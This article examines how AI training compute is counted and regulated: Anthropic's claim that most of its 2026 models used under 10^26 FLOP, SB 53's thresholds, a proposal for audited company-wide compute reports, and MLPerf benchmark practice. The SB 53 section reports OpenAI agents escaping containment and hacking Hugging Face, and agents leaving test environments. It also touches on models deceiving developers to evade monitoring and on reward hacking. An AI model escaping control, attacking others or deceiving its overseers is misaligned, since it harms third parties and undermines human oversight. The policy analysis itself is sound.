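Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less. The models below that threshold included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report on the post, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

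Leading developers usually keep these figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. The disclosure also benefits the company by advertising its efficient training and supporting its proposal for a lower threshold. On the other hand, a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to volunteer that most of its new models are below the legal threshold.

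The statement is hard to use as data because it names no models and gives no counting method. "Most" could mean six models in ten or nine in ten. A year's releases also include small models such as Haiku 5.5, which few people would expect to be near 10^26. The statement's most informative detail is that some of the models below the threshold were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

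*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a follow-up message from McCandlish confirming that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, not just pretraining. It is still unclear whether the reinforcement learning compute covers all the rollouts or only the updates, and whether Anthropic counts a teacher model's training.

### An invented model at 7 × 10^25

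Suppose a developer reports 7 × 10^25 FLOP for a model, with 6 × 10^25 for pretraining and 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Full recomputation during pretraining added a third to the operations. The developer also generated synthetic data with another model, trained a teacher for distillation, and abandoned several branches.

| Work | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Does SB 53 count it? |
|---|---|---|
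| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 7.0 | Yes |
| Recomputation in pretraining | 2.0 | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Synthetic data | 1.2 | Unclear |
| Training the teacher | 2.5 | Unclear |
| Abandoned branches | 1.5 | Probably not |
| **Everything** | **14.2** | |

None of the four extra items alone puts the model over the 10^26 threshold, but any two together do, except synthetic data and abandoned branches, which bring the total to 9.7 × 10^25. Two developers could do identical work and report totals that differ by a factor of two, one well below the threshold and the other well above it.

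The choice of rules also affects how much measurement error the developer can tolerate. Without recomputation, the total is 7 × 10^25, and the true figure would have to be 43 percent higher to reach the threshold. Counting recomputation raises the total to 9 × 10^25, which reduces that margin to 11 percent. Meta's two counts for Llama 3.1 405B differed by 16 percent.

The ambiguity hardly matters for a much smaller model. With the same proportions of extra work, only models reported at more than about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP could exceed the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic's statement is therefore fairly safe for the models that used "considerably less", if that means a third or a fifth of the threshold, and weakest for any model that came close to it.

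To make the statement checkable, Anthropic would have to name the models and give the total training compute for each, or at least a range. It would also have to say what each total includes and, for a model built on an earlier one, whether the earlier training counts. If it also published chip-hours, chip type and average utilisation, readers could calculate the compute a second way. None of this requires publishing a model's design or the size of its training data.

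Anthropic could also show the records to an auditor and publish only the auditor's conclusion. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations for independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. An auditor with that access could check the compute with little extra work.

### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

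Until developers publish more, outsiders have to estimate training compute from indirect evidence. When Epoch AI lacks the inputs for either formula, it sometimes estimates a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known.

Epoch AI's database grades entries by how uncertain they are. Epoch AI gives 90 percent odds that the true value is within a factor of about 3 of the estimate for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" entries and about 30 for "speculative" ones. Even a "confident" estimate of 7 × 10^25 would therefore cover roughly 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. That is precise enough to follow a trend across hundreds of models, but not to determine whether this model is above California's 10^26 threshold.

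McCandlish's statement is a particular problem for estimates from benchmark scores. If a developer finds better algorithms, its models score higher for the same compute, so estimates based on older models overstate how much compute it used. Estimates for Claude could be systematically too high for this reason, and adding more benchmarks wouldn't correct them.

A comment under backslashN's post shows how easily an outside estimate can move. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of leading models, had put the pretraining of the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, which gives

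6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After reading the disclosure, he suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

His estimate fell by a factor of four, from three times the threshold to below it. Part of the change comes from his estimate of the model's size, which he infers from Anthropic's likely profit margin on serving Claude. He had assumed 60 to 70 percent chip utilisation and now thinks it may be about 40 percent. At lower utilisation, each token costs more to produce, so the model has to be smaller to give the same margin.

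Both sets of assumptions are plausible. Nesov chose the new estimate to agree with Anthropic's statement, so it can't be used to check that statement. He also thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. This is compatible with the word "most" in Anthropic's statement, but nobody outside Anthropic can test that claim without model names.

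As with Epoch AI's first estimate for R1-Zero, a few published numbers were worth more than a careful model of the missing ones.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described 10^26 as a starting point, according to McCandlish. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a different rule in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the federal government. It would cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 FLOP if those developers also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

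SB 53 uses revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties, but a start-up that trains a model above 10^26 still has the basic ones. Under Anthropic's proposal, a start-up below both the revenue and spending limits would have no duties, however much compute it used. The spending limit would cover a company that invests heavily while its revenue is still low, which a revenue test alone would miss.

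David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued it would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers that large laboratories could absorb more easily. He also pointed out that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

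The worry about small companies would be a strong objection to a bare threshold of 10^25, but it is much weaker against Anthropic's June proposal, which would exempt a company with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending. The proposal could still affect smaller firms indirectly, for example if the companies whose models they use raised prices or withdrew models. Sacks would be right if a legislature adopted the lower threshold but dropped the financial conditions.

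His comparison with 10^27 looks doubtful after McCandlish's statement. If models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26, at least part of the frontier is less than ten times above 10^25, rather than a hundred times. Other developers may use far more, and McCandlish says Anthropic can't see their data. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a lower threshold could add more models from Anthropic than from most other developers, which he considers reasonable.

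Heim and his co-authors object that the EU's 10^25 threshold captures too many older models. The same objection applies to Anthropic's proposal, because its financial conditions would exclude small developers but not old models from large developers, such as Llama 3.1 405B. The lower threshold would also still miss some capable models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Beam.

The threshold also affects enforcement. At 40 percent utilisation, 29,000 H100 chips would need about 100 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 2,900 chips could perform 10^25 in the same time. A regulator looking for undeclared runs would therefore have many more clusters to watch if the threshold were 10^25. backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because dangerous models might not need them. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous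 abilities require. He guesses that Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could achieve the same with a third of that, which would be right at California's threshold. If so, a model could leave the scope of the law without becoming less capable.

### Letting capabilities decide

Many people in this debate want the law to take models' capabilities into account. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before SB 53 passed, favoured using more than a compute test. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* summarises its approach as combining capabilities, risk levels and effects such as the number of commercial users, with thresholds that officials can update. Anthropic's June proposal keeps a compute threshold for now but suggests a capability threshold may make sense later,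 as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. McCandlish wants rules to take into account both capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research.

It is difficult to find a measure that tracks capability and is also hard to manipulate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was also first author on the 2020 paper that set out the six-operations rule. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

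The figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on Kaplan's article, compare loss with a capability score that Anthropic derives from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was clearly the more capable model. Total compute is a better measure in this respect because it includes reinforcement learning, but it still understates the effect of reasoning training.

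Kaplan also warns that developers could game a limit on loss, and that such a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and auditors stationed inside the company. Together, these are probably a better guide to danger than any single number. But they don't help a developer determine before training whether the law applies, and California's department has to prefer measures that do. A compute threshold can still serve this purpose if the law also lets regulators cover a model below the threshold once tests show that it is dangerous, as the EU's law does.

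### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish blames the reliance on 10^26 FLOP for leaving the incident outside the law. That explanation is incomplete at best, because a developer must report an incident only if it passes two separate tests.

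One test of whether a developer must report an incident is training compute, because the duty covers only incidents that involve a frontier model. SB 53 merely encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models. The compute OpenAI used to train the model or models in the Hugging Face attack isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether they exceeded the threshold. McCandlish may be right that they didn't.

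The other test is the definition of a *critical safety incident*, which has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

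A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Press accounts of the Hugging Face attack describe a break-in but no deaths, injuries or damage on this scale. A loss of control without injury doesn't count, even if the model then attacks another company.

Only the part about deception could have applied without physical harm or enormous damage. It would require evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI, and it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic breaking away from testing environments, so a developer might try to rely on that exclusion. Whether the exclusion applied would depend on what the test was for and what the agents did after they left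 the testing environment.

Lowering the compute threshold would therefore probably not have been enough to make the attack reportable. If the model had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 would have made it a frontier model, but OpenAI would still have had no duty to report a loss of control in which nobody was hurt. Anthropic's June proposal would not have changed this. It lowers the compute threshold but still requires death or bodily injury before a loss of control must be reported, and drops that requirement only for the theft or malicious modification of a model's weights. If the model had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have exceeded the existing threshold, and the incident definition alone would have excluded the attack.

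California's November recommendations would broaden the definition of incidents to include cases of lost control such as the Hugging Face attack. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. If legislators adopt these changes but keep the compute threshold at 10^26, the developer of a model below that threshold would still not have to report a similar attack. The recommendations would also have developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which cannot be determined from a single model's training compute.

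## A 2026 proposal for company-wide compute reports

A company can keep all its models below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and still use most of its chips to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November 2026, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the research group AI Futures Project proposed a report that would show this. AI companies would regularly publish how they divide all their compute among serving customers, capabilities research, other research, safeguards and idle chips, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

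Dean and Larsen want companies to slow AI development by moving chips away from capabilities research, and the reports would show whether a company had done so. On the group's blog a day later, they roughly estimated that a 15 percent cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They also wrote that they had published quickly and were not very confident in any given detail.

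They illustrate the report with a company before and after such a shift:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities total, which falls from 66 to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen describe the second row as part of customer service, but the shares add up to 100 percent only if the second row is separate from the third.

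### A different quantity from a model's training compute

A model's training compute relates to one set of weights and can build up over many months. A company-wide report would cover all use of every chip over a fixed period, such as two weeks. It would include the experiments and failed runs that a count for the finished model mostly leaves out, and would list them mostly under capabilities research. In Kyutai's Moshi project, experiments and failed runs took up most of the chip time. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) covers itemised reports for one model or project. These can also include failed runs, but not the chips that serve customers or work on something else.

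The proposal measures chip time instead of operations, which changes how large activities appear relative to each other. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero would look about 16 times larger relative to pretraining in a company-wide report than in a FLOP count, because the chips did much less arithmetic per hour than during pretraining. Recomputation needs no special rule because the chip hours already include it.

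There is also a policy reason to count experiments. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that if companies delay only their large training runs, better algorithms will accumulate unused and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities once the runs resume. Anthropic's statement that many of its recent gains came from algorithms makes this concern more plausible.

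Percentages alone can hide growth in total compute. A company that halved the share of compute it uses for capabilities research while doubling its number of chips would be doing as much of that research as before. To notice this, readers need the total as well as the shares.

### The log and the idle chips

Under the proposal, a company would log the chip-hours, chip type, time and responsible person or account for every job. For a research job, the company would also identify the code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents the job started, and any agent that started the job. For customer use, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the conversation feeds into training. It would also keep the conversation itself unless it had agreed with the customer to store no data.

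Idle compute includes downtime, spare chips kept ready for failures, and new racks that haven't started work. A job log doesn't record these directly, so the company also needs an inventory of its chips. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, which provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the logged jobs add up to 31.2 million, the remaining 2.4 million, or 7 percent, were idle. A chip running a job counts as in use even if it spends most of its time waiting for memory, as R1-Zero's chips did.

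The inventory depends on which chips count as the company's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether this capacity counts as the developer's, since the developer may not be able to move it to research. If the company in Dean and Larsen's first example counted another 20 units of partner capacity for every 100 of its own, its capabilities share would fall from 66 to 55 percent without any change in its research.

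### Adding up hours on different chips

A new chip can do as much computation in an hour as an old one does in several. Dean and Larsen would therefore convert all hours into a common unit such as the *H100-equivalent*, which expresses a chip's performance as a multiple of an NVIDIA H100's. Analysts already use this unit to estimate worldwide capacity, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported. But the multiple depends on which measure of performance is used.

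Suppose a company uses H100s for safety research, H200s for capabilities research and B300s for serving customers. By peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic, an H200 equals one H100 and a B300 equals about 2.3. The company runs the same model on all three and measures 1,000 tokens per second on an H100, 1,200 on an H200 and 4,000 on a B300 (these measurements are invented). By measured speed, an H200 equals 1.2 H100s and a B300 equals 4.

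| Chip and use | Chip-hours | H100-equivalent hours by peak rate | Share | H100-equivalent hours by measured speed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, safety research | 200,000 | 200,000 | 12% | 200,000 | 8% |
| H200, capabilities research | 300,000 | 300,000 | 18% | 360,000 | 14% |
| B300, serving customers | 500,000 | 1,150,000 | 70% | 2,000,000 | 78% |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **1,650,000** | **100%** | **2,560,000** | **100%** |

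Capabilities research accounts for 30 percent of compute by raw hours, 18 percent by peak rate and 14 percent by measured speed. The company would exceed a 15 percent cap under the first two measures and meet it under the third. If it moved its capabilities research to the newer B300s, weighting hours by chip speed would raise that share instead of lowering it.

Real chips differ by similar amounts. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index models AI agents that have 262,000 tokens of context stored and process about 1,000 new ones per request. NVIDIA's GB300, which is built around the B300, scores eight times as high as an H200 on the index. NVIDIA's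 Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, make up 73 percent of the world's capacity by this index but only 50 percent by peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic.

The index is a model, though, and its predictions can be far off. In a test with Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half its predicted speed. If an H200 reached its full predicted speed, the GB300 would be about four times as fast, rather than the predicted eight.

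Peak rates don't provide a single conversion between chips either. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support. If each chip were rated in its fastest format, a B200 would count as about 4.5 H100s, twice the 16-bit ratio. The same page lists the H200's memory speed as 4.8 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100, so the H200 can generate text faster even though the two chips have the same peak arithmetic rate.

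No single ratio suits every job, because training and serving customers strain different parts of a chip. A company that kept its ratios private could pick ones that gave the most convenient shares, or change them between reports and create an apparent trend. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their ratios. Readers could then judge whether the ratios are reasonable, but to recalculate the shares they would also need the raw hours on each type of chip in each category, so companies should publish those too.

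### What counts as capabilities work

AI systems and human reviewers would sort the logged jobs. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. This covers training stronger models, producing or filtering data, experimenting on algorithms, and using AI inside the company to support any of these. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases. But they think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use the "other research" category for work that greatly increases capabilities.

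Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a more detailed definition. They expect it to be imprecise about which work improves capabilities, and they would rather count too much than too little. Treating everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simpler, but it would give companies no reason to shift chips towards safety research or customers. If their definition proves too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

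Counting too much would hinder safety research under a strict cap. For example, a better way to detect when a model cheats on its training tasks makes the model safer and probably also more useful. If this work counted toward the cap, it would compete for compute with the training of the next model. Companies could report such mixed work on a separate line to make the dispute visible, but a cap would still have to include or exclude it.

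The difficulty also affects comparisons with figures that companies already publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a voluntary snapshot of how the company allocates compute. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety in one week of July. Dean and Larsen's first example puts 4 percent of all compute in other research. As a share of research compute, that is 4 out of 68, or about 6 percent. The definitions still differ, because Anthropic counts fields such as alignment and interpretability as safety work, while Dean and Larsen would exclude any work in those fields that also improves capabilities.

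### Publication and audit

Besides the shares and conversion ratios, each report would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects classified as something other than capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If misclassified projects used a tenth of the compute in that category, the chance of drawing at least one would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 percent. If they used 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the project was misclassified.

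Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. The reports would later move to documents where false statements carry heavier penalties, such as financial disclosures.

According to Lifland, the auditor has to check both that the compute it can see follows the claimed split and that it can see all of the compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on international oversight, lists the amount and allocation of compute among things outsiders could verify now or soon.

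An uncooperative developer makes all of these errors larger, and Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their method too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even when companies have strong reasons to misreport. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and only real audits could confirm it. A reported 15 percent for capabilities research could really be 21 percent if the 6 percent is a share of all the company's compute, but at most about 16 percent if it is a share of the reported figure. In the invented company above, the choice of conversion ratio alone moved the result by four percentage points.

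An auditor must also be independent. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel some pressure to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters.

### California's narrower recommendation

The Governor of California released a report by a panel of experts on 18 November, the day after Dean and Larsen published their proposal. The report recommends that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. It also recommends that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, instead of letting companies choose their own.

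The panel's figure for compute used for automation would cover less than Dean and Larsen's capabilities total, but it is unclear whether it would include the experiments that AI agents start. Suppose a company's agents use 5 percent of its compute to plan experiments and write code, the experiments they start use another 30 percent, and experiments designed by people use 25 percent. The panel's figure could then be 5 or 35 percent, while the capabilities total would be 60 percent. A company could calculate either figure from Dean and Larsen's log, which links each research job to the agent that started it.

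The choice would matter more under a legal limit. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the recommendations would let the state cap the compute a company uses to have AI do AI research. A cap that covered only the agents' own compute might leave most of the automated research unrestricted. None of the recommendations was law by early December 2026, and the legislature was due to return on 7 December.

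### Secrecy and cost

Companies may object that such reports reveal trade secrets. Anthropic redacted much of a METR report on how fast its models were improving. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. This is a good reason not to publish the log, but a weaker reason to withhold a handful of percentages. The projects that Dean and Larsen would have companies describe publicly are also outside capabilities research.

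The company may even be able to hide most of the log from the auditor. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that record evidence of what a company's chips were doing. The company keeps the evidence, and the auditor gets only *hashes*, short codes that would no longer match the evidence if anyone altered it. The auditor can later pick a random part of the evidence for the company to load into a secure system, which reveals only what both sides agreed in advance it could reveal.

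Another objection is the amount of work the reports would require. Even Kyutai's project involved thousands of training runs, and a large developer would have to classify far more jobs every two weeks. Westover and Sheffield reduce the work by treating activities that need little compute as negligible, so reviewers can concentrate on the largest jobs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has argued that common accounting standards would also help companies manage their own compute budgets. Larsen and Dean add that if companies build and test the process now, governments could write rules more quickly later.

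Anthropic's snapshot suggests that a large developer can already do this sorting at least roughly. But the snapshot covers only one week, and how a company divides its compute can change sharply when a big training run starts or ends.

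## MLPerf Training: repeated runs and the choice of average

A company that converts hours on different chips into a common unit needs to know how fast each chip trains a model in practice. The best-known public measurements come from MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks that the engineering consortium MLCommons runs roughly twice a year. Chip makers, cloud companies and server makers time their own systems and submit the results. MLPerf's rules for repeating and averaging runs are more developed than anything in current safety disclosures, but only some of them suit a leading model that a developer trains once.

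### Time to a fixed quality

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* defines a result as the wall-clock time a system takes to train a given model on a given dataset to a target quality. In the test based on GPT-OSS 20B, a small mixture-of-experts model, the target is a prediction error of 3.34 on text kept out of training.

Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* warns that submitters could easily manipulate a simpler measure, the number of examples processed per second, by using larger *batches*. A batch is the set of examples a model processes between two updates of its weights. Larger batches keep the chips busier, but the model may learn less from each example. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that the image classifier ResNet-50 needed 64 passes through the data to reach the target with batches of about 4,000 images. With batches of 16,000, it could need more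 than 80 passes and 30 percent more computation. If the larger batches let the chips process images 20 percent faster, training would still take 8 percent longer.

Low-precision arithmetic can cause a similar problem, because the loss of accuracy may appear only late in training, after a short speed test would have ended.

MLCommons published its latest round, version 6.1, on 16 November 2026. One of its seven tasks uses the design of DeepSeek-V3. The times below are from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. The last column gives each time multiplied by the number of chips.

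| System | Chips | Minutes to target | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,100 |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,300 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |

The fastest entry, with 10,240 chips, used 72 percent more chip time than the entry with 1,024 chips of the same type. Each of its batches had fewer than two texts per chip, so the chips probably spent more of their time exchanging results. A developer planning a long run would learn more from the last column than from the record time.

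### Repeated runs and the reference

Two runs of the same task on the same machine rarely take equally long. Training starts from random weights and reads the data in random order, so runs need different numbers of passes through the data to reach the target. Software generates these random choices from a starting number called the *seed*. Mattson and colleagues changed only the seed and got different numbers of passes. On one task, in which a model learns to play Go, results varied considerably even with the same seed. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't guarantee repeatable results, and it would let a submitter search for a seed that reaches the target quickly.

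MLCommons has submitters run each task several times, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest. The number of runs depends on the task, partly because some tasks' results vary more than others, as Dell explains. The GPT-OSS 20B task requires ten runs. In version 3.0, an older round, the minimum was 3 for GPT-3, 5 for most image tasks, 10 for several others and 40 for medical image segmentation. Dropping the extremes from three runs leaves only the median, while dropping them from 40 leaves 38 runs, so a second unusually slow run would still affect the average. MLCommons estimates that published results are still uncertain by very roughly 2.5 percent for image tasks and 5 percent for the rest.

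Submitters also run a *reference implementation*, MLCommons' standard version of each task, or compare their runs with its published results. If a run reaches the target in fewer passes than the reference with the same settings, MLCommons scales its time up. A run that took 45 minutes and 9 passes, where the reference needs 10, would count as 50 minutes. Dell describes an automatic check that treats any submission that beats the reference as invalid. Either way, submitters gain no advantage from needing fewer passes than the reference and have to do the same training in less time.

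These rules apply to the *closed* division, which compares systems on the same model. The *open* division allows different models and training methods. Closed entries may still use different number formats, down to 4 bits in version 3.0, as long as the model reaches the target.

Reducing the variation at its source can take less computing time than repeating runs. MLCommons (2026) describes how a task force did this for GPT-OSS 20B. Part of the variation came from reshuffling the test text before every check, so the task force used the same 1,024 texts each time. It also changed a setting in the software that updates the weights and standardised how the starting weights are drawn. These changes cut the standard deviation from about 15 percent of the mean to below 5 percent. Matching that precision by repetition alone would have taken nine times as many runs, at about six and a half hours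 each.

The test still can't measure small differences within a single run, because it checks the model only once every 12,288 texts, which is 5 to 7 percent of a run of 170,000 to 250,000 texts. A model that reaches the target just after one check has to train until the next. Averaging ten runs smooths out the resulting variation but leaves the result about half an interval too high.

### Tuning for the test

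Vendors know the tasks months in advance and can assign engineers to each one, which few customers could afford. Schilling reports in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, an article on the German site Hardwareluxx, that better software raised AMD's results by about 20 percent on unchanged hardware and NVIDIA's by 20 to 85 percent. NVIDIA (2026) puts the gain from its new Vera Rubin chips at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the task, so software can matter as much as a new generation of hardware. Customers gain little from such software improvements unless they also work for other models.

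Several rules limit this kind of tuning. For GPT-OSS 20B, submitters may adjust only three settings: the batch size, the *learning rate* (how far each update moves the weights) and how gradually the learning rate rises at the start. In the DeepSeek-V3 task, batches must contain at least 15,360 texts, because MLCommons (2026) wants to prevent "hero runs" with small batches that no one would use in production.

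MLPerf's submission rules require code and logs, which other submitters can inspect and use to file objections. Kanter explains in his slides on the benchmark that submitters may borrow each other's settings and resubmit, which reduces the advantage of finding a good setting first. The review committee can exclude a deceptive entry by a two-thirds vote, but its deliberations are confidential, and it may waive problems that change performance by less than 2 percent.

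For advertising, MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone comparing results to state differences in version, division and chip count, and to say whether MLCommons verified the results. They also forbid comparisons with results from outside MLPerf. NVIDIA follows the verification rule when it labels some later, faster reruns "unverified". Safety disclosures could use a similar rule for comparisons, since readers often compare compute figures that developers calculated in different ways.

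None of these rules limits how much effort a vendor puts into a known task, so an MLPerf result is better evidence of the speed experts can get from a system than of the speed a typical developer will get.

### Ten runs and four summaries

Suppose a system trains the same model to the same target ten times, and the runs take 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102, 103, 104 and 142 minutes. The ordinary mean is 105 minutes. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the other eight, which gives a *trimmed mean* of 101.25 minutes.

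| Summary | Minutes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 98 | How fast was the best run? |
| Median | 101 | How long does a typical run take? |
| Trimmed mean | 101.25 | How long do runs take on average, without the two extremes? |
| Mean | 105 | How much machine time does each run use on average? |

The median or the trimmed mean is usually best for comparing two systems, because one run slowed by a broken network cable shouldn't determine the result. The trimmed mean uses more of the data but protects less against outliers. If the 104-minute run had also taken 142 minutes, the trimmed mean would have risen to 106 minutes, while the median would have stayed at 101.

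Only the mean works for budgeting, because multiplying it by the number of runs gives the total machine time. Here, ten runs with a mean of 105 minutes kept the machine busy for 1,050 minutes. Multiplying the median by ten would leave out 40 minutes that the owner still has to pay for, nearly all of them from the slow run.

A careful reader would want to know what caused an outlier before dropping it. If the slow run processed the same amount of data as the others, something probably delayed the machine. If it needed 40 percent more data to reach the target, the machine ran at its usual speed but the training converged more slowly. In that case the slow run is evidence about the training method, and a developer should expect more runs like it.

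### When the fastest run is informative

Engineers often time a piece of code many times and report the minimum, which makes sense when the work is identical each time. If a chip repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times, other programs or network traffic can slow it down, but nothing can make it do less arithmetic. The fastest time is therefore closest to the time the work takes without interference, and more repetitions usually bring it closer. The chip should already be at its normal working temperature, because a cool chip may briefly run faster than it can sustain.

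In training to a quality target, the amount of work varies too. A run that needs 250,000 texts takes 47 percent longer than one that needs 170,000, even on an equally fast machine, so the fastest run is mostly the luckiest one. If times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percent, as GPT-OSS 20B's originally was, the best of ten runs averages 23 percent below the mean and the best of three 13 percent below. A vendor that reported its best of ten would seem to need about 12 percent less time than an equally fast competitor that reported its best of three. Mattson (2020) adds that training times vary more with large batches, so luck could matter most on the largest clusters.

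### Differences between identical chips

Repeating a test on one chip doesn't show how fast other chips of the same model are. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, tested more than 90 percent of the chips in each of five large computing centres, including the Summit supercomputer with its 27,648 NVIDIA V100s, and collected over 18,800 hours of data. For their main test, every chip multiplied the same large matrices 100 times after a warm-up run, and they mostly used medians to limit the effect of one-off delays.

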